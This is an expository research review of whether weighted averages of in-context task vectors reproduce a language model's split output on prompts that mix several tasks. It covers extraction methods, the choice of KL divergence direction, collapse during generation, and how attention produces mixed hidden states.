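# Do weighted averages of task vectors reproduce a language model's output on mixed-task prompts?

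## Task vectors, mixed prompts and the question between them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Most such prompts show one task, but a prompt can also mix several. In this one, some countries come with their capital, some with a language and some with their first letter:

```
Norway → Oslo
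Brazil → Portuguese
Kenya → K
Egypt → Arabic
Canada → Ottawa
Peru → P
Japan →
```

"Tokyo", "Japanese" and "J" are all reasonable continuations, and language models tend to give more than one of them substantial probability. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) named this effect task superposition in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and measured it on prompts much like the one above. One of their prompts mixed addition in digits with addition written out in English, French and Spanish. Llama-3 70B assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the four correct answers, leaving about 0.02 for everything else.

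When a prompt shows only one task, researchers can extract a task vector from the model's internal activations, which makes the model perform that task with no examples present. Given a mixed-task prompt, the model may internally form a weighted average of the single-task vectors. If so, computing that average and writing it into the model might reproduce the prompt's split output. Xiong and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) found that the average does produce a mixture of answers, but not quite the same mixture as the prompt.

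### From a prompt to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. It first computes a score for each token, the logit z. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "Tokyo" exceeds that of "Japanese" by 2, then "Tokyo" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other tokens' logits are. When an answer has several tokens, such as "one hundred and seventy-four", Xiong and colleagues multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of each later token given the ones before it.

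The computation runs through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector per token position, the hidden state. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model that recurs in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 28 layers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

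where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of a small feed-forward network, and a_ℓj is the output of attention head number j. The hidden state that the last layer leaves at the last position fixes the logits, and with them the output.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the hidden states at those positions. Since transformers already compute weighted averages, it is less strange to expect one at the end of a mixed-task prompt.

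Each input-output example in the prompt is a demonstration, and the final input, which the model must answer, is the query. With k demonstrations of a task f, the prompt is [x_1, f(x_1), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query], usually with a separator such as an arrow or an equals sign after every input. The model produces its answer right after the last separator, so the hidden state at that separator is a sensible place to look for a compact representation of the task, if one exists.

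### How to extract a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning breaks into two stages. The lower layers compress the demonstrations into a vector θ, and the upper layers apply θ to the query. An ordinary run doesn't separate these stages cleanly. The hidden state at the last separator may already carry information about the query, and the upper layers can still attend to the demonstrations directly. The extraction procedure deals with both problems:

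1. Write a prompt with demonstrations of one task (Apple → Red, Lime → Green) and end it with a dummy query and a separator (Plum →).
2. Run the model and record the hidden state at that last separator after some layer L. This is θ.
3. Run the model again on a new query and a separator alone (Corn →), with no demonstrations. At layer L, overwrite the hidden state at the separator with θ, then let the remaining layers finish. If θ carries the task, the output is "Yellow".
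4. Try every layer L and keep the one with the best accuracy on a development set.

The overwriting in step 3 is activation patching, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) defines as replacing activations with those from a different run. Because the patch replaces whatever the position held, the token there doesn't matter. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using the dummy, but that worked poorly. The best layer was an intermediate one, at a similar depth in models of quite different sizes.

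Later work usually averages over many prompts. Xiong and colleagues record the hidden state at the last separator for 100 prompts, each with its own query and 60 demonstrations of the same task, and take the mean. Averaging dilutes what is specific to any one query and keeps what the prompts share, including the task.

Hendel and colleagues tested their version on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, in seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They compared a full prompt, a bare query with the task vector patched in, and a bare query with nothing patched in. The patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the bare query reached only 10–20%. These are models from 2021 to 2023, so the figures are history by now, but they established the idea. The averages also hide a good deal of spread, as a few rows from their full results show:

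| Model and task | Bare query | Query with task vector | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, letter to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-J 6B, next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

GPT-J was more accurate on the next-letter task with the task vector than with the prompt the vector came from, but on the translation task, Pythia's accuracy with the vector was only about a third of its accuracy with the prompt.

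Hendel and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on mixing. In the first, they extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors of the same task lay closer together than vectors of different tasks, so it is reasonable to speak of "the" vector for a task and to average it with another. In the second, they gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector of a conflicting one. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "to uppercase", the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and the vector for the gerund, it produced the gerund 95% of the time. The state at one position can thus largely override contrary demonstrations, which is the main reason to think that a blended state at that position might account for a blended output.

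But these results all measure accuracy, which depends only on the answer the model gives. If the top token decides, a run that puts 0.95 probability on "Tokyo" and one that puts 0.55 on it both count as correct. A task vector can therefore score as well as its prompt and still produce a rather different distribution. That difference is harmless when the goal is to perform one task, but it matters when the goal is to reproduce how a mixed prompt splits probability between tasks.

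Not every model has a good task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the comparison with ordinary prompting on a wider set of 33 tasks, and Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied small transformers that they trained from scratch on synthetic problems. Yang and colleagues count a task vector as formed when the patched run comes close to the full prompt and beats the bare query. On linear regression, a three-layer model with a patched vector reached a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The full prompt did somewhat better than the vector. When they used a separator between input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had, they found no evidence of a task encoding. They conclude that a model may encode a task only weakly, or spread it over several places. If the vector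 for task A alone falls short of the prompt for task A alone, then some of the mismatch at a half-and-half mixture comes from the vector itself rather than from averaging.

### Function vectors, and adding as against replacing

Todd and colleagues derived a similar vector in a different way. They averaged the hidden state over prompts for a task, then added this mean to the hidden state of a new run instead of overwriting it. This worked a little in GPT-J, where adding the antonym vector at layer 12 made the model produce antonyms for 24.3% of bare queries. They then looked for a more effective vector.

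Their method finds the attention heads that carry the task. They run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which give it no consistent task to infer. They then replace one head's output with its mean output on unshuffled prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They repeat this for every head, average the effect over tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effect (10 of 448 in GPT-J). A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' mean outputs on that task's prompts.

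Adding the function vector to a hidden state about a third of the way up GPT-J raised average accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks. Adding the plain mean hidden state at the same depth reached only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. (These tests cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten demonstrations, so they flatter the absolute numbers.)

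The difference between replacing and adding is easy to write down. With h for the existing hidden state and v for the vector, injection means one of these:

- replacement (patching): h becomes v
- addition: h becomes h + v

Replacing a hidden state discards everything the position had accumulated, including any information about the query, so later layers must retrieve the query again through attention. Adding a vector keeps the old content and shifts it. Adding a whole hidden state is a poor choice because it double-counts the content common to all hidden states at that kind of position. This may partly explain why the plain mean did so badly in Todd and colleagues' test while patching did well in the earlier one, although the two studies also used different datasets and prompt formats. A function vector avoids some of the double counting because it comes from a few attention heads with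 a measured effect on the task.

Both kinds of vector are activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt. They differ from a fine-tuning offset, which is a model's weights after further training minus its weights before. Ilharco and colleagues coined the name "task vector" for that offset, and Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name.

### Weighted averages and the mixing weight λ

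A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. For two task vectors it has the form

v(λ) = λ · v_A + (1 − λ) · v_B, with λ between 0 and 1.

In two dimensions, if v_A = (4, 0) and v_B = (0, 2), the combination at λ = 0.5 is (2, 1), the midpoint. At λ = 0.75 it is (3, 0.5), three quarters of the way from v_B to v_A. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the combination moves along the straight segment from v_B to v_A. The plain sum (4, 2) lies off the segment because its weights add up to two. With three tasks, the possible combinations form a triangle, with the equal mixture at its centre.

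In a mixed-task prompt, the same λ is the share of demonstrations that come from task A. If 45 of 60 demonstrations come from task A and 15 from task B, then λ = 0.75. An experimenter can therefore compare the model's output on a mixed-task prompt with share λ to its output on a bare query with v(λ) injected.

It makes little difference to the definition whether the injection replaces or adds. Since the weights sum to one,

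h + λ · v_A + (1 − λ) · v_B = λ · (h + v_A) + (1 − λ) · (h + v_B),

so adding an averaged vector lands the hidden state on the segment between the two states that the single vectors would have produced.

### Mixture and composition

When tasks are mixed, a correct answer to any one of them will do. A composition applies one task to the result of another, so only the combined answer is correct. Suppose the tasks are "name the capital" and "write in capital letters", and the query is "Japan". A mixture splits its probability between "Tokyo" and "JAPAN", while the composition gives "TOKYO". A test of mixing would count probability on "TOKYO" as other mass, meaning probability on answers that are correct for none of the mixed tasks.

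Mixing and composition can overlap in practice. Xiong and colleagues remark that a model given examples of addition and of translation can also produce the sum in another language, which is a composition. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studies composition directly, using prompts that contain examples of both the simple tasks and the composite one. It measures accuracy only on composite queries, and more composite examples raised that accuracy across models. A prompt can therefore contain several tasks without being a test of mixing. The vector arithmetic also differs. Todd and colleagues build vectors for composed tasks by adding two function vectors and subtracting a third, which is not a convex combination because one weight is negative.

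### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model averages its task vectors" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The *location claim* is that the hidden state of a mixed-task prompt lies between the vectors of the single tasks. To test it, a researcher runs mixed prompts, records the hidden states and measures how close they come to the segment or triangle formed by those vectors, without injecting any vector into the model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a demanding version of this test in synthetic settings, such as sequences of rolls from one of several biased dice. In these settings, the posterior (the probability of each candidate task given the prompt) has an exact formula. The study extracts a set of convex weights from each hidden state and compares them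 with that posterior.

Many plots average over prompts, which can mislead here. If a model commits to a single task on every prompt, and half of the prompts end up at v_A and half at v_B, the mean lies at the midpoint even though no individual prompt does. Even when individual states do lie between the vectors, this is only correlational evidence until someone intervenes on them, because the later layers may not use that feature of the state.

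The *mixture claim* is that injecting v(λ) into a bare query gives substantial probability to the correct answers to both tasks. Testing it requires an intervention, but the criterion is lenient. For example, an injection at λ = 0.5 meets it with 0.30 on "Tokyo", 0.25 on "Japanese" and 0.45 on unrelated tokens.

The *matching claim* is that the injection yields the same output distribution as the mixed prompt. If the half-and-half prompt gives 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 in that invented example, the mixture claim holds and the matching claim fails badly. To test for a match, an experimenter has to run both conditions on the same queries over the whole range of λ and compare entire distributions, including the other mass. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. It should be computed separately for each query, because two conditions can agree on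 average and still disagree on every input.

Xiong and colleagues offer evidence for the location claim and the mixture claim, and they report that averaged vectors do not fully reproduce the effect of the mixed prompt. These findings are compatible, because a mixed prompt could give a different output from the injection even if its hidden state at layer L equals v(λ) exactly. The model's upper layers can still attend to the demonstrations in the mixed prompt, and the injected run has no demonstrations.

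## What models output when a prompt mixes tasks

To match a mixed-task prompt, an averaged vector has to reproduce the model's output distribution on that prompt, which often favors some tasks over others. Xiong and colleagues measured this distribution in the large pretrained models GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, using four sets of three or four tasks. Each prompt held 20 demonstrations of every task in its set, 60 or 80 in all, in random order. They ran 100 prompts per set and recorded the probability of each task's correct answer. Because each task had equally many demonstrations, a calibrated model would have given each answer a third or a quarter of the probability.

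### The probability of a whole answer

Some of these answers are long. For the query 91+83 in the addition prompt, the four correct answers are "174", "one hundred and seventy-four", "cent soixante-quatorze" and "ciento setenta y cuatro". As a formula, the product of token probabilities for an answer with the tokens u_1 to u_N is

P(answer) = P(u_1 | prompt) × P(u_2 | prompt, u_1) × … × P(u_N | prompt, u_1, …, u_(N−1))

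If "one" has a probability of 0.15 and each of the six tokens after it has a probability of 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of 0.15 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.13. If those six tokens have a probability of only 0.90 each, the answer's probability drops to about 0.08.

A whole answer is never more probable than its first token. The formula also covers only one exact spelling. "One hundred seventy-four", without the "and", is a correct sum in English, but its probability is counted in the other mass. The measured figure for spelled-out answers is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the task.

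### Several answers, in uneven shares

The models showed task superposition, but each gave much more probability to some tasks than to others, and the favoured tasks differed between models. Tasks that asked for the last letter of a word got almost no probability. This may have little to do with mixing, since a model that cannot find the last letter when that is the only task will not find it in a mixture either.

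An averaged vector must reproduce these leanings to match the model's output on a mixed prompt. If injecting the vector split the probability evenly between tasks, the output would be better calibrated than the prompt's but would not match it.

The leanings may arise because models assign some tasks a higher probability than others before they see any examples. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a simpler setting, where language models were given sequences of biased coin flips. The models often started with skewed probabilities for heads and tails, then updated them on the flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from those initial probabilities. The flips also affected the models' output more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

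Carried over to tasks, the idea amounts to counting with a head start. Let n_t be the number of demonstrations of task t, and let α_t be a number of imaginary demonstrations that stand for the model's initial expectation. The model then gives task t the probability

(n_t + α_t) / (sum of all n + sum of all α)

In the addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the digit answer a probability of 0.52, where a calibrated model would have given 0.25. With 20 real demonstrations per task, and no initial expectation favouring the other three tasks, the model's initial expectation of digit addition would have to equal 45 imaginary demonstrations, since (20 + 45) / (80 + 45) = 0.52. That is more than twice the number of real demonstrations of the task. If an initial expectation does explain the preference for the digit answer, the preference should fade as the prompt gets longer. If it persists in very long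 prompts, something else must be producing it, such as a lasting bias towards short answers or digits.

### The scaling test

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether larger models spread their probability better. They used the Qwen-1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and six tasks on a two-digit number: repeat it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it and square it. For the query 54 the six correct answers are 54, −54, 55, 53, 108 and 2916. Each prompt had 60 demonstrations, divided among the tasks in one of three ways:

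- ten demonstrations of each task
- half of the demonstrations from "add one" and a tenth from each other task
- shares that alternate between 0.25 and 0.083, or 15 and 5 demonstrations

They ran 100 prompts for each division and computed two measures. The first, r, is the number of tasks, out of six, whose correct answers are among the model's six most likely outputs. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from each task's share of the demonstrations.

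Larger models had a higher r, except that the 4B model scored slightly below the 1.8B model when half of the demonstrations came from "add one". Larger models also had a lower KL divergence, which the paper calls small for the 7B and 14B models. The paper concludes that larger models solve more tasks in parallel and calibrate better to the prompt. The abstract of the 2025 conference version repeats this claim word for word from the first version of October 2024.

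The evidence for "more tasks in parallel" is reasonable, but r is a lenient measure. A model that gives 0.90 to one correct answer and 0.02 to each of the other five gets a perfect six, because no wrong answer ranks above them. So r measures whether the right candidates are near the top, but not how the model divides the probability among them. The claim about calibration depends entirely on the KL divergence.

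### How far from calibrated is a KL divergence of 1.5?

A critic of the paper pointed out that its best KL divergence for the even division is about 1.5, and that this is a long way from calibrated. The scale has no intuitive unit, so it helps to work out an example. Write D for the even distribution, 1/6 on each task, and P for the model's probabilities. The critic measures the divergence as

KL(D‖P) = Σ D_i ln(D_i / P_i)

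If a model puts a probability of 0.90 on one task and 0.02 on each of the other five, those five contribute 5 × (1/6) × ln(0.1667 / 0.02) ≈ 1.77. The first task contributes (1/6) × ln(0.1667 / 0.90) ≈ −0.28. The total is about 1.49, so a model can reach the best reported value while giving very little probability to five of the six tasks.

The paper defines the divergence the other way round:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / D_i)

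The two directions can give very different numbers. The first four rows of the table below are the critic's examples. The last row adds a distribution that reaches 1.5 by the paper's formula.

| Probabilities on the six answers | KL(D‖P), critic's direction | KL(P‖D), paper's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 on three, 0.004 on three | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 on one, 0.02 on five | 1.49 | 1.31 |
| 0.20 on five, 0.00001 on one | 1.47 | 0.18 |
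| 0.74, 0.20, 0.032, 0.016, 0.008, 0.004 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 on one, 0.01 on five | 2.05 | 1.51 |

The critic's direction gives a large value when a model leaves any task near zero probability, even if it matches the others perfectly, as in the third row. The paper's direction changes little when a single task is missing, but it grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tasks, reaching its maximum of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 when one task has all of it. A value of 1.5 in the paper's direction would therefore mean that the model had put nearly all its probability on one task, which is worse than most of the critic's examples.

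The objection holds for both directions of the KL divergence, but the size of the failure depends on which direction the published numbers use. In the direction with a ceiling of 1.79, a best value of 1.5 would leave the smaller models almost no room to do worse, and it would be odd to call 1.5 small. This suggests that the numbers were calculated in the critic's direction, which has no ceiling. If so, the larger Qwen models might be spreading their probability quite evenly over five tasks and missing the sixth, or they might be favouring one task heavily. A single KL value can't distinguish these cases, which would be very different targets for an averaged vector.

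Taken literally, the formula also makes the paper's divergence infinite for every language model. D is zero for every output that is not a correct answer to one of the tasks, but the softmax gives every token some probability, so each such output adds an infinite term, P ln(P/0). The paper's finite values must therefore come from a restricted sum, presumably over the task answers alone. A restricted sum can be negative if the probabilities in it don't add up to one. A model that puts 0.01 on each of the six answers and 0.94 on nonsense would score 6 × 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.1667) ≈ −0.17, which is lower than the zero of a perfectly calibrated model. It is safer to rescale the task probabilities so that they sum to one, compute the divergence on those, and report the total probability of all other outputs separately.

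For comparison, Llama-3 70B's four probabilities on the addition prompt give a divergence of about 0.2 in either direction, and the maximum in the direction the paper uses is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The model does mix the tasks, though unevenly. This result comes from a single prompt and a model five times the size of the largest in the scaling test, so it is weak evidence about the trend. But it does show that a poor score on six number tasks is no reason to dismiss task superposition altogether. The critic objects to the claim of calibration, which is a different property from superposition.

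Averaging over prompts can hide poor calibration, just as it can hide where individual hidden states lie. Plots of average probability have this problem, but the scaling test avoids it if it computes the divergence for each prompt before averaging, as its description suggests.

### Collapse within an answer and across answers

When a prompt mixes tasks, a model can assign probability to the answers to several tasks at once, but it can output only one token at a time. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, models tend to continue with a single task. They call this generation collapse and treat it as a limitation, though they give no figures for it. The plain-language summary of their conference paper says a model can "solve math equations and translate text at the same time", which is true of the probabilities but not usually of the generated text. They hope for decoding methods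 that can continue several tasks, and point to "superposed decoding", which generates several streams of text from one pass.

A true mixture must collapse in this way within a single answer. If a person picks one of the four addition tasks at random and writes out its answer, the first word could come from any of the four. Once the person has written "one", only the English task is possible, so by Bayes' rule its probability rises to 1, and the remaining words must be "hundred and seventy-four". A model that still gave weight to all four tasks after "one" might write "one hundred soixante-quatorze", which is not a correct answer to any of them.

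In the number tasks, the first token can narrow down the task without fully determining it. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, three of the six answers to the query 54 (54, 55 and 53) begin with the token "5". In an even mixture, generating that token rules out the other three tasks and raises the probability of each remaining task from 1/6 to 1/3. The second digit then determines which task the output follows.

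The measured probability of a long answer also depends on this kind of collapse, because it is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If Llama-3 70B had not settled on English after "one", the later tokens would have had probabilities well below 1, and the whole answer could hardly have had a probability of 0.13. Someone who wants all four answers can sample several times, or branch at the first token and complete each branch.

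Collapse across successive answers is a separate question. Suppose someone appends a new query to the prompt, lets the model sample an answer from its probabilities, leaves that answer in the prompt, and repeats. Each answer then serves as another demonstration. If the model happened to answer with task A a few times, A's share of the demonstrations would grow, and one might expect the model to eventually stop answering with task B.

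The critic's reply is that a calibrated model would not behave like this. With n_A demonstrations of task A and n_B of task B, it chooses A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B), and whichever task it chooses gains one demonstration. This process is Pólya's urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The expected share of A stays where it is at every step. Writing n for n_A + n_B and s for the share n_A / n, the expected share after the next answer is

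(n_A + s) / (n + 1) = (s·n + s) / (n + 1) = s

The actual share wanders at first and then settles, because each new answer matters less as the prompt grows. If the prompt starts with A_0 and B_0 demonstrations, the share x on which it settles has a density proportional to

x^(A_0 − 1) · (1 − x)^(B_0 − 1)

If the prompt starts with more than one demonstration of each task, this density falls to zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and peaks near the initial share. With 20 demonstrations of each, the final share of A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. A calibrated model would therefore keep mixing the tasks indefinitely, in roughly the original proportion.

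A model that slides into one task over successive answers was therefore not calibrated. Even a modest, constant leaning is enough to cause the slide. Suppose that at equal counts the model is twice as likely to choose A as B, and that this factor of two persists as the counts change. Leaving chance aside, n_A then grows as the square of n_B. Starting from 20 demonstrations of each, B's share falls from a half to a third after about 80 answers and to a sixth after about 560, and continues towards zero. The pretrained models leaned so strongly that some collapse across answers would not be surprising.

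The critic's point may not contradict the paper, since the passage on generation collapse is about tokens after the first one and so seems to describe a single answer. A comparison with injected vectors should use the first answer after the prompt, because later answers would reflect the model's own earlier choices as well as the original demonstrations.

### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used models that are at least two years old, and a limited search found no repeat of them on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, which tested 12 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Its prompts mark each task with a symbol. In one set, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash means "swap the two words". The query "* Rich Humble #" has both symbols, so the correct answer is "Proud Poor".

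Models often performed only one of the two tasks, either giving opposites ("Poor Proud") or swapping the words ("Humble Rich"). With more examples of opposites in the prompt, more answers gave only opposites, and fewer gave the swap or the combination. The study suggests that a model matches the query to a task's examples with probability proportional to their number, which would amount to calibration. The data support the direction of the effect better than strict proportionality. They also count finished answers over many queries, so they can't distinguish a model that splits its probability between tasks on every query from one that puts all of it on a single task each time.

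When the researchers in the same study changed the symbols on the composite examples and queries, adding more examples of the simple tasks made little difference. The models relied mainly on symbols, and less on content, to pick out relevant examples. In prompts such as the country list or the number tasks, every demonstration has the same format as the query, so all of them can affect the output. When formats differ, a task's share of the demonstrations that look like the query may matter more than its share of the whole prompt.

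Research on the newest models has tested related abilities, and the results are mostly discouraging for calibration. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models were told to choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the frontier models almost always chose the same action. One open model, Nemotron, picked the action named in the instruction 56% of the time when its stated probability was 1%. In another condition, models made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones. With a stated probability of one half, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each action in all 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. A model that fills a quota in this way corrects every deviation from the target share, but in the urn deviations persist.

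The models did much better with an external source of randomness. The frontier models then chose the less likely action in 179, 178 and 168 of 960 decisions, where exact compliance would give 166. They could therefore apply the stated probabilities, but had difficulty producing the randomness themselves. However, an instruction to randomise is quite different from a prompt full of conflicting demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues found that flips outweigh instructions, which is a reason not to infer how models respond to one from how they respond to the other.

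*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models across families and release years do not update accurately on evidence when they answer without explicit reasoning. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the coin-flip result. The coin-flip task requires only a running count, while the later study also asked models to use their beliefs to design experiments. A mixed-task prompt lies somewhere in between, because the model has to recognise which task each demonstration shows before it can count the demonstrations of each task.

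Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is a more direct reason to expect a change since 2024. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that this training reduces the effective number of continuations open to a model at each step. When the researchers forced tuned models to replace their top-ranked token partway through an answer, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that the course of an answer is set early. Given a prompt split evenly between two tasks, such a model might put 0.98 of its probability on one of them. An averaged vector could then match the prompt's output just by making the model do that one task, so a fair test of averaging needs prompts on which the model divides its probability between tasks.

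## Where mixed prompts lie inside the model, and how attention puts them there

If a model splits its output between tasks, its hidden state may lie between the vectors of those tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 8B, using two sets of three tasks. In one set, the input is a pair of numbers such as "37@52=", and the tasks are to copy the first number, copy the second, or add them. In the other set, the input is a two-digit number, and the tasks are to write it out in French, German, or Italian.

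Xiong and colleagues extracted vectors from single-task prompts and from prompts that mixed the tasks in various proportions, such as half French and half German with no Italian. They took the vectors for the number pairs from layer 14 and those for translation from layer 19, where single-task vectors had worked best, and plotted them on two axes. Vectors from an even three-way mixture fell roughly in the middle, and vectors from a two-task mixture fell roughly on the line between the single-task groups for those two tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the model combines task vectors internally when it processes a mixed prompt.

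### How the projection works

A hidden state in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 entries, so a flat plot has to discard nearly all of them. Xiong and colleagues chose the two axes by linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This method starts from labelled groups of vectors and finds directions along which the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. For a direction w, it maximises

J(w) = (wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

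where S_B describes how the group means scatter around the overall mean, and S_W describes how the vectors scatter around the mean of their own group. Suppose the means of two groups differ by 4 horizontally and by 6 vertically, but each group has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. LDA picks an axis close to the horizontal one, because the vertical difference is small next to the vertical spread. This suits hidden states, which vary between queries for many reasons unrelated to the task.

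Three group means always lie in a plane, so LDA on three groups yields at most two useful axes. How to interpret the plot therefore depends on which groups were used to fit LDA, which the paper doesn't specify. If only the single-task groups were used, the mixed prompts were new data, and their position between the groups is a real finding. If the mixed groups were also used, the axes were also chosen to separate the mixtures, which would make the plot tidier than the data. Even then, LDA treats the groups as unordered labels and has no information about the proportions, so the fit doesn't force the half-and-half group to land between its two parent groups. The arrangement is therefore evidence in both cases.

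The clean separation of the single-task groups is much weaker evidence. With 100 vectors per group, as in the extraction procedure, LDA could separate almost any three groups in 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels were random.

### Displacement off the plane

A projection like this is linear, so a weighted average of task vectors lands at the same weighted average of their projected points. But a state can land there without being a weighted average of the task vectors. For example, if the single-task vectors are (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the plot keeps only the first two coordinates, a mixed state at (1.3, 1.3, 10) appears almost exactly at the centre of the triangle they form. The state is actually 10 units away from that triangle, whose longest side is under 6. In Llama-3 8B, a state can vary in 4,094 dimensions without changing a two-axis plot.

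Such a displacement is plausible. A model might have a feature that is active when demonstrations conflict. Single-task prompts would not activate it, so fitting an LDA on those prompts would give no basis for an axis along it. Later layers could still use the feature, and no average of single-task vectors would contain it. An averaged vector would then fail to match the mixed prompt even though the plot looked perfect.

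A full test would measure distances in all 4,096 dimensions. With two tasks, the point on the line through v_A and v_B that is nearest to a hidden state h has the mixing weight

λ̂ = (h − v_B) · (v_A − v_B) / ‖v_A − v_B‖²

and the displacement from the line is e = h − v(λ̂). The test would report λ̂ for every prompt next to task A's share of the demonstrations, and the length of e relative to the distance between v_A and v_B. A λ̂ below 0 or above 1 means that the state lies beyond one end of the segment. For three tasks, the same calculation looks for the nearest point in the triangle. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* does extract convex weights from individual hidden states, but in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks.

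These distances need a baseline because noise adds up over many dimensions. If each of 4,096 entries varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical state lies 0.05 × √4096 = 3.2 from its group's mean. Single-task prompts scatter just as much, so a distance of 3.2 doesn't show whether mixing has an effect. Suppose mixing adds a consistent displacement of length 1. The typical distance of a single prompt rises only from 3.2 to about 3.35, which is easy to miss. Averaging e over 100 prompts shrinks the noise to 0.32, so the displacement stands out. The test should therefore also report the mean of e over many mixed prompts, with the same figure for single-task prompts that weren't used to compute v_A and v_B. Subtracting e from a mixed prompt's hidden state would then test whether the displacement affects the output.

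### Why attention should produce a weighted average

There is a simple mechanical reason to expect a mixed state between the single-task ones, since every attention head outputs a weighted average. At the last position, a head computes a query vector q (which is different from the query, the final input of the prompt). At every position j up to the last it computes a key vector k_j and a value vector u_j. The attention weights are

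β_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the list of numbers in q. The head's output is the sum of β_j · u_j over all positions.

Now group the positions by task. Let M_A be the total attention weight on demonstrations of task A, M_B the total on demonstrations of task B, and M_0 the total on everything else, such as the final input. The output is then

output = M_A · ū_A + M_B · ū_B + M_0 · ū_0

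where ū_A is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors in task A's demonstrations, and likewise for the others. So the head does mix the tasks, and the weight of each task is its attention mass. The number of demonstrations matters only through its effect on that mass.

Take a prompt with three French demonstrations followed by three German ones, and suppose that a head gives the six of them these weights:

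| Demonstration | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 | German 1 | German 2 | German 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

French has a mass of 0.30 and German a mass of 0.70, although each has half of the demonstrations. If every French demonstration supplies the vector (4, 0) and every German one supplies (0, 2), the output is (1.2, 1.4), while an average weighted by counts would be (2, 1). If the German demonstrations came first, French would have a mass of 0.70 and German 0.30.

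Shuffling hides this effect. Over the 20 possible orders of three French and three German demonstrations, French has a mean attention mass of 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With 30 demonstrations of each and a similar change in attention from the start of the prompt to the end, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03. Xiong and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in their output tests. If they did so here too, their mixed vectors would match the counts even if the model weights demonstrations by attention. Sorted prompts would show whether the weights follow counts or attention masses, since the two then differ.

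For the head's output to lie exactly on the segment between its two single-task outputs, the mass M_0 must also be the same in the mixed prompt as in the single-task prompts, and each demonstration of a task must supply roughly the same vector regardless of its position and context. The mixing weight is then M_A / (M_A + M_B).

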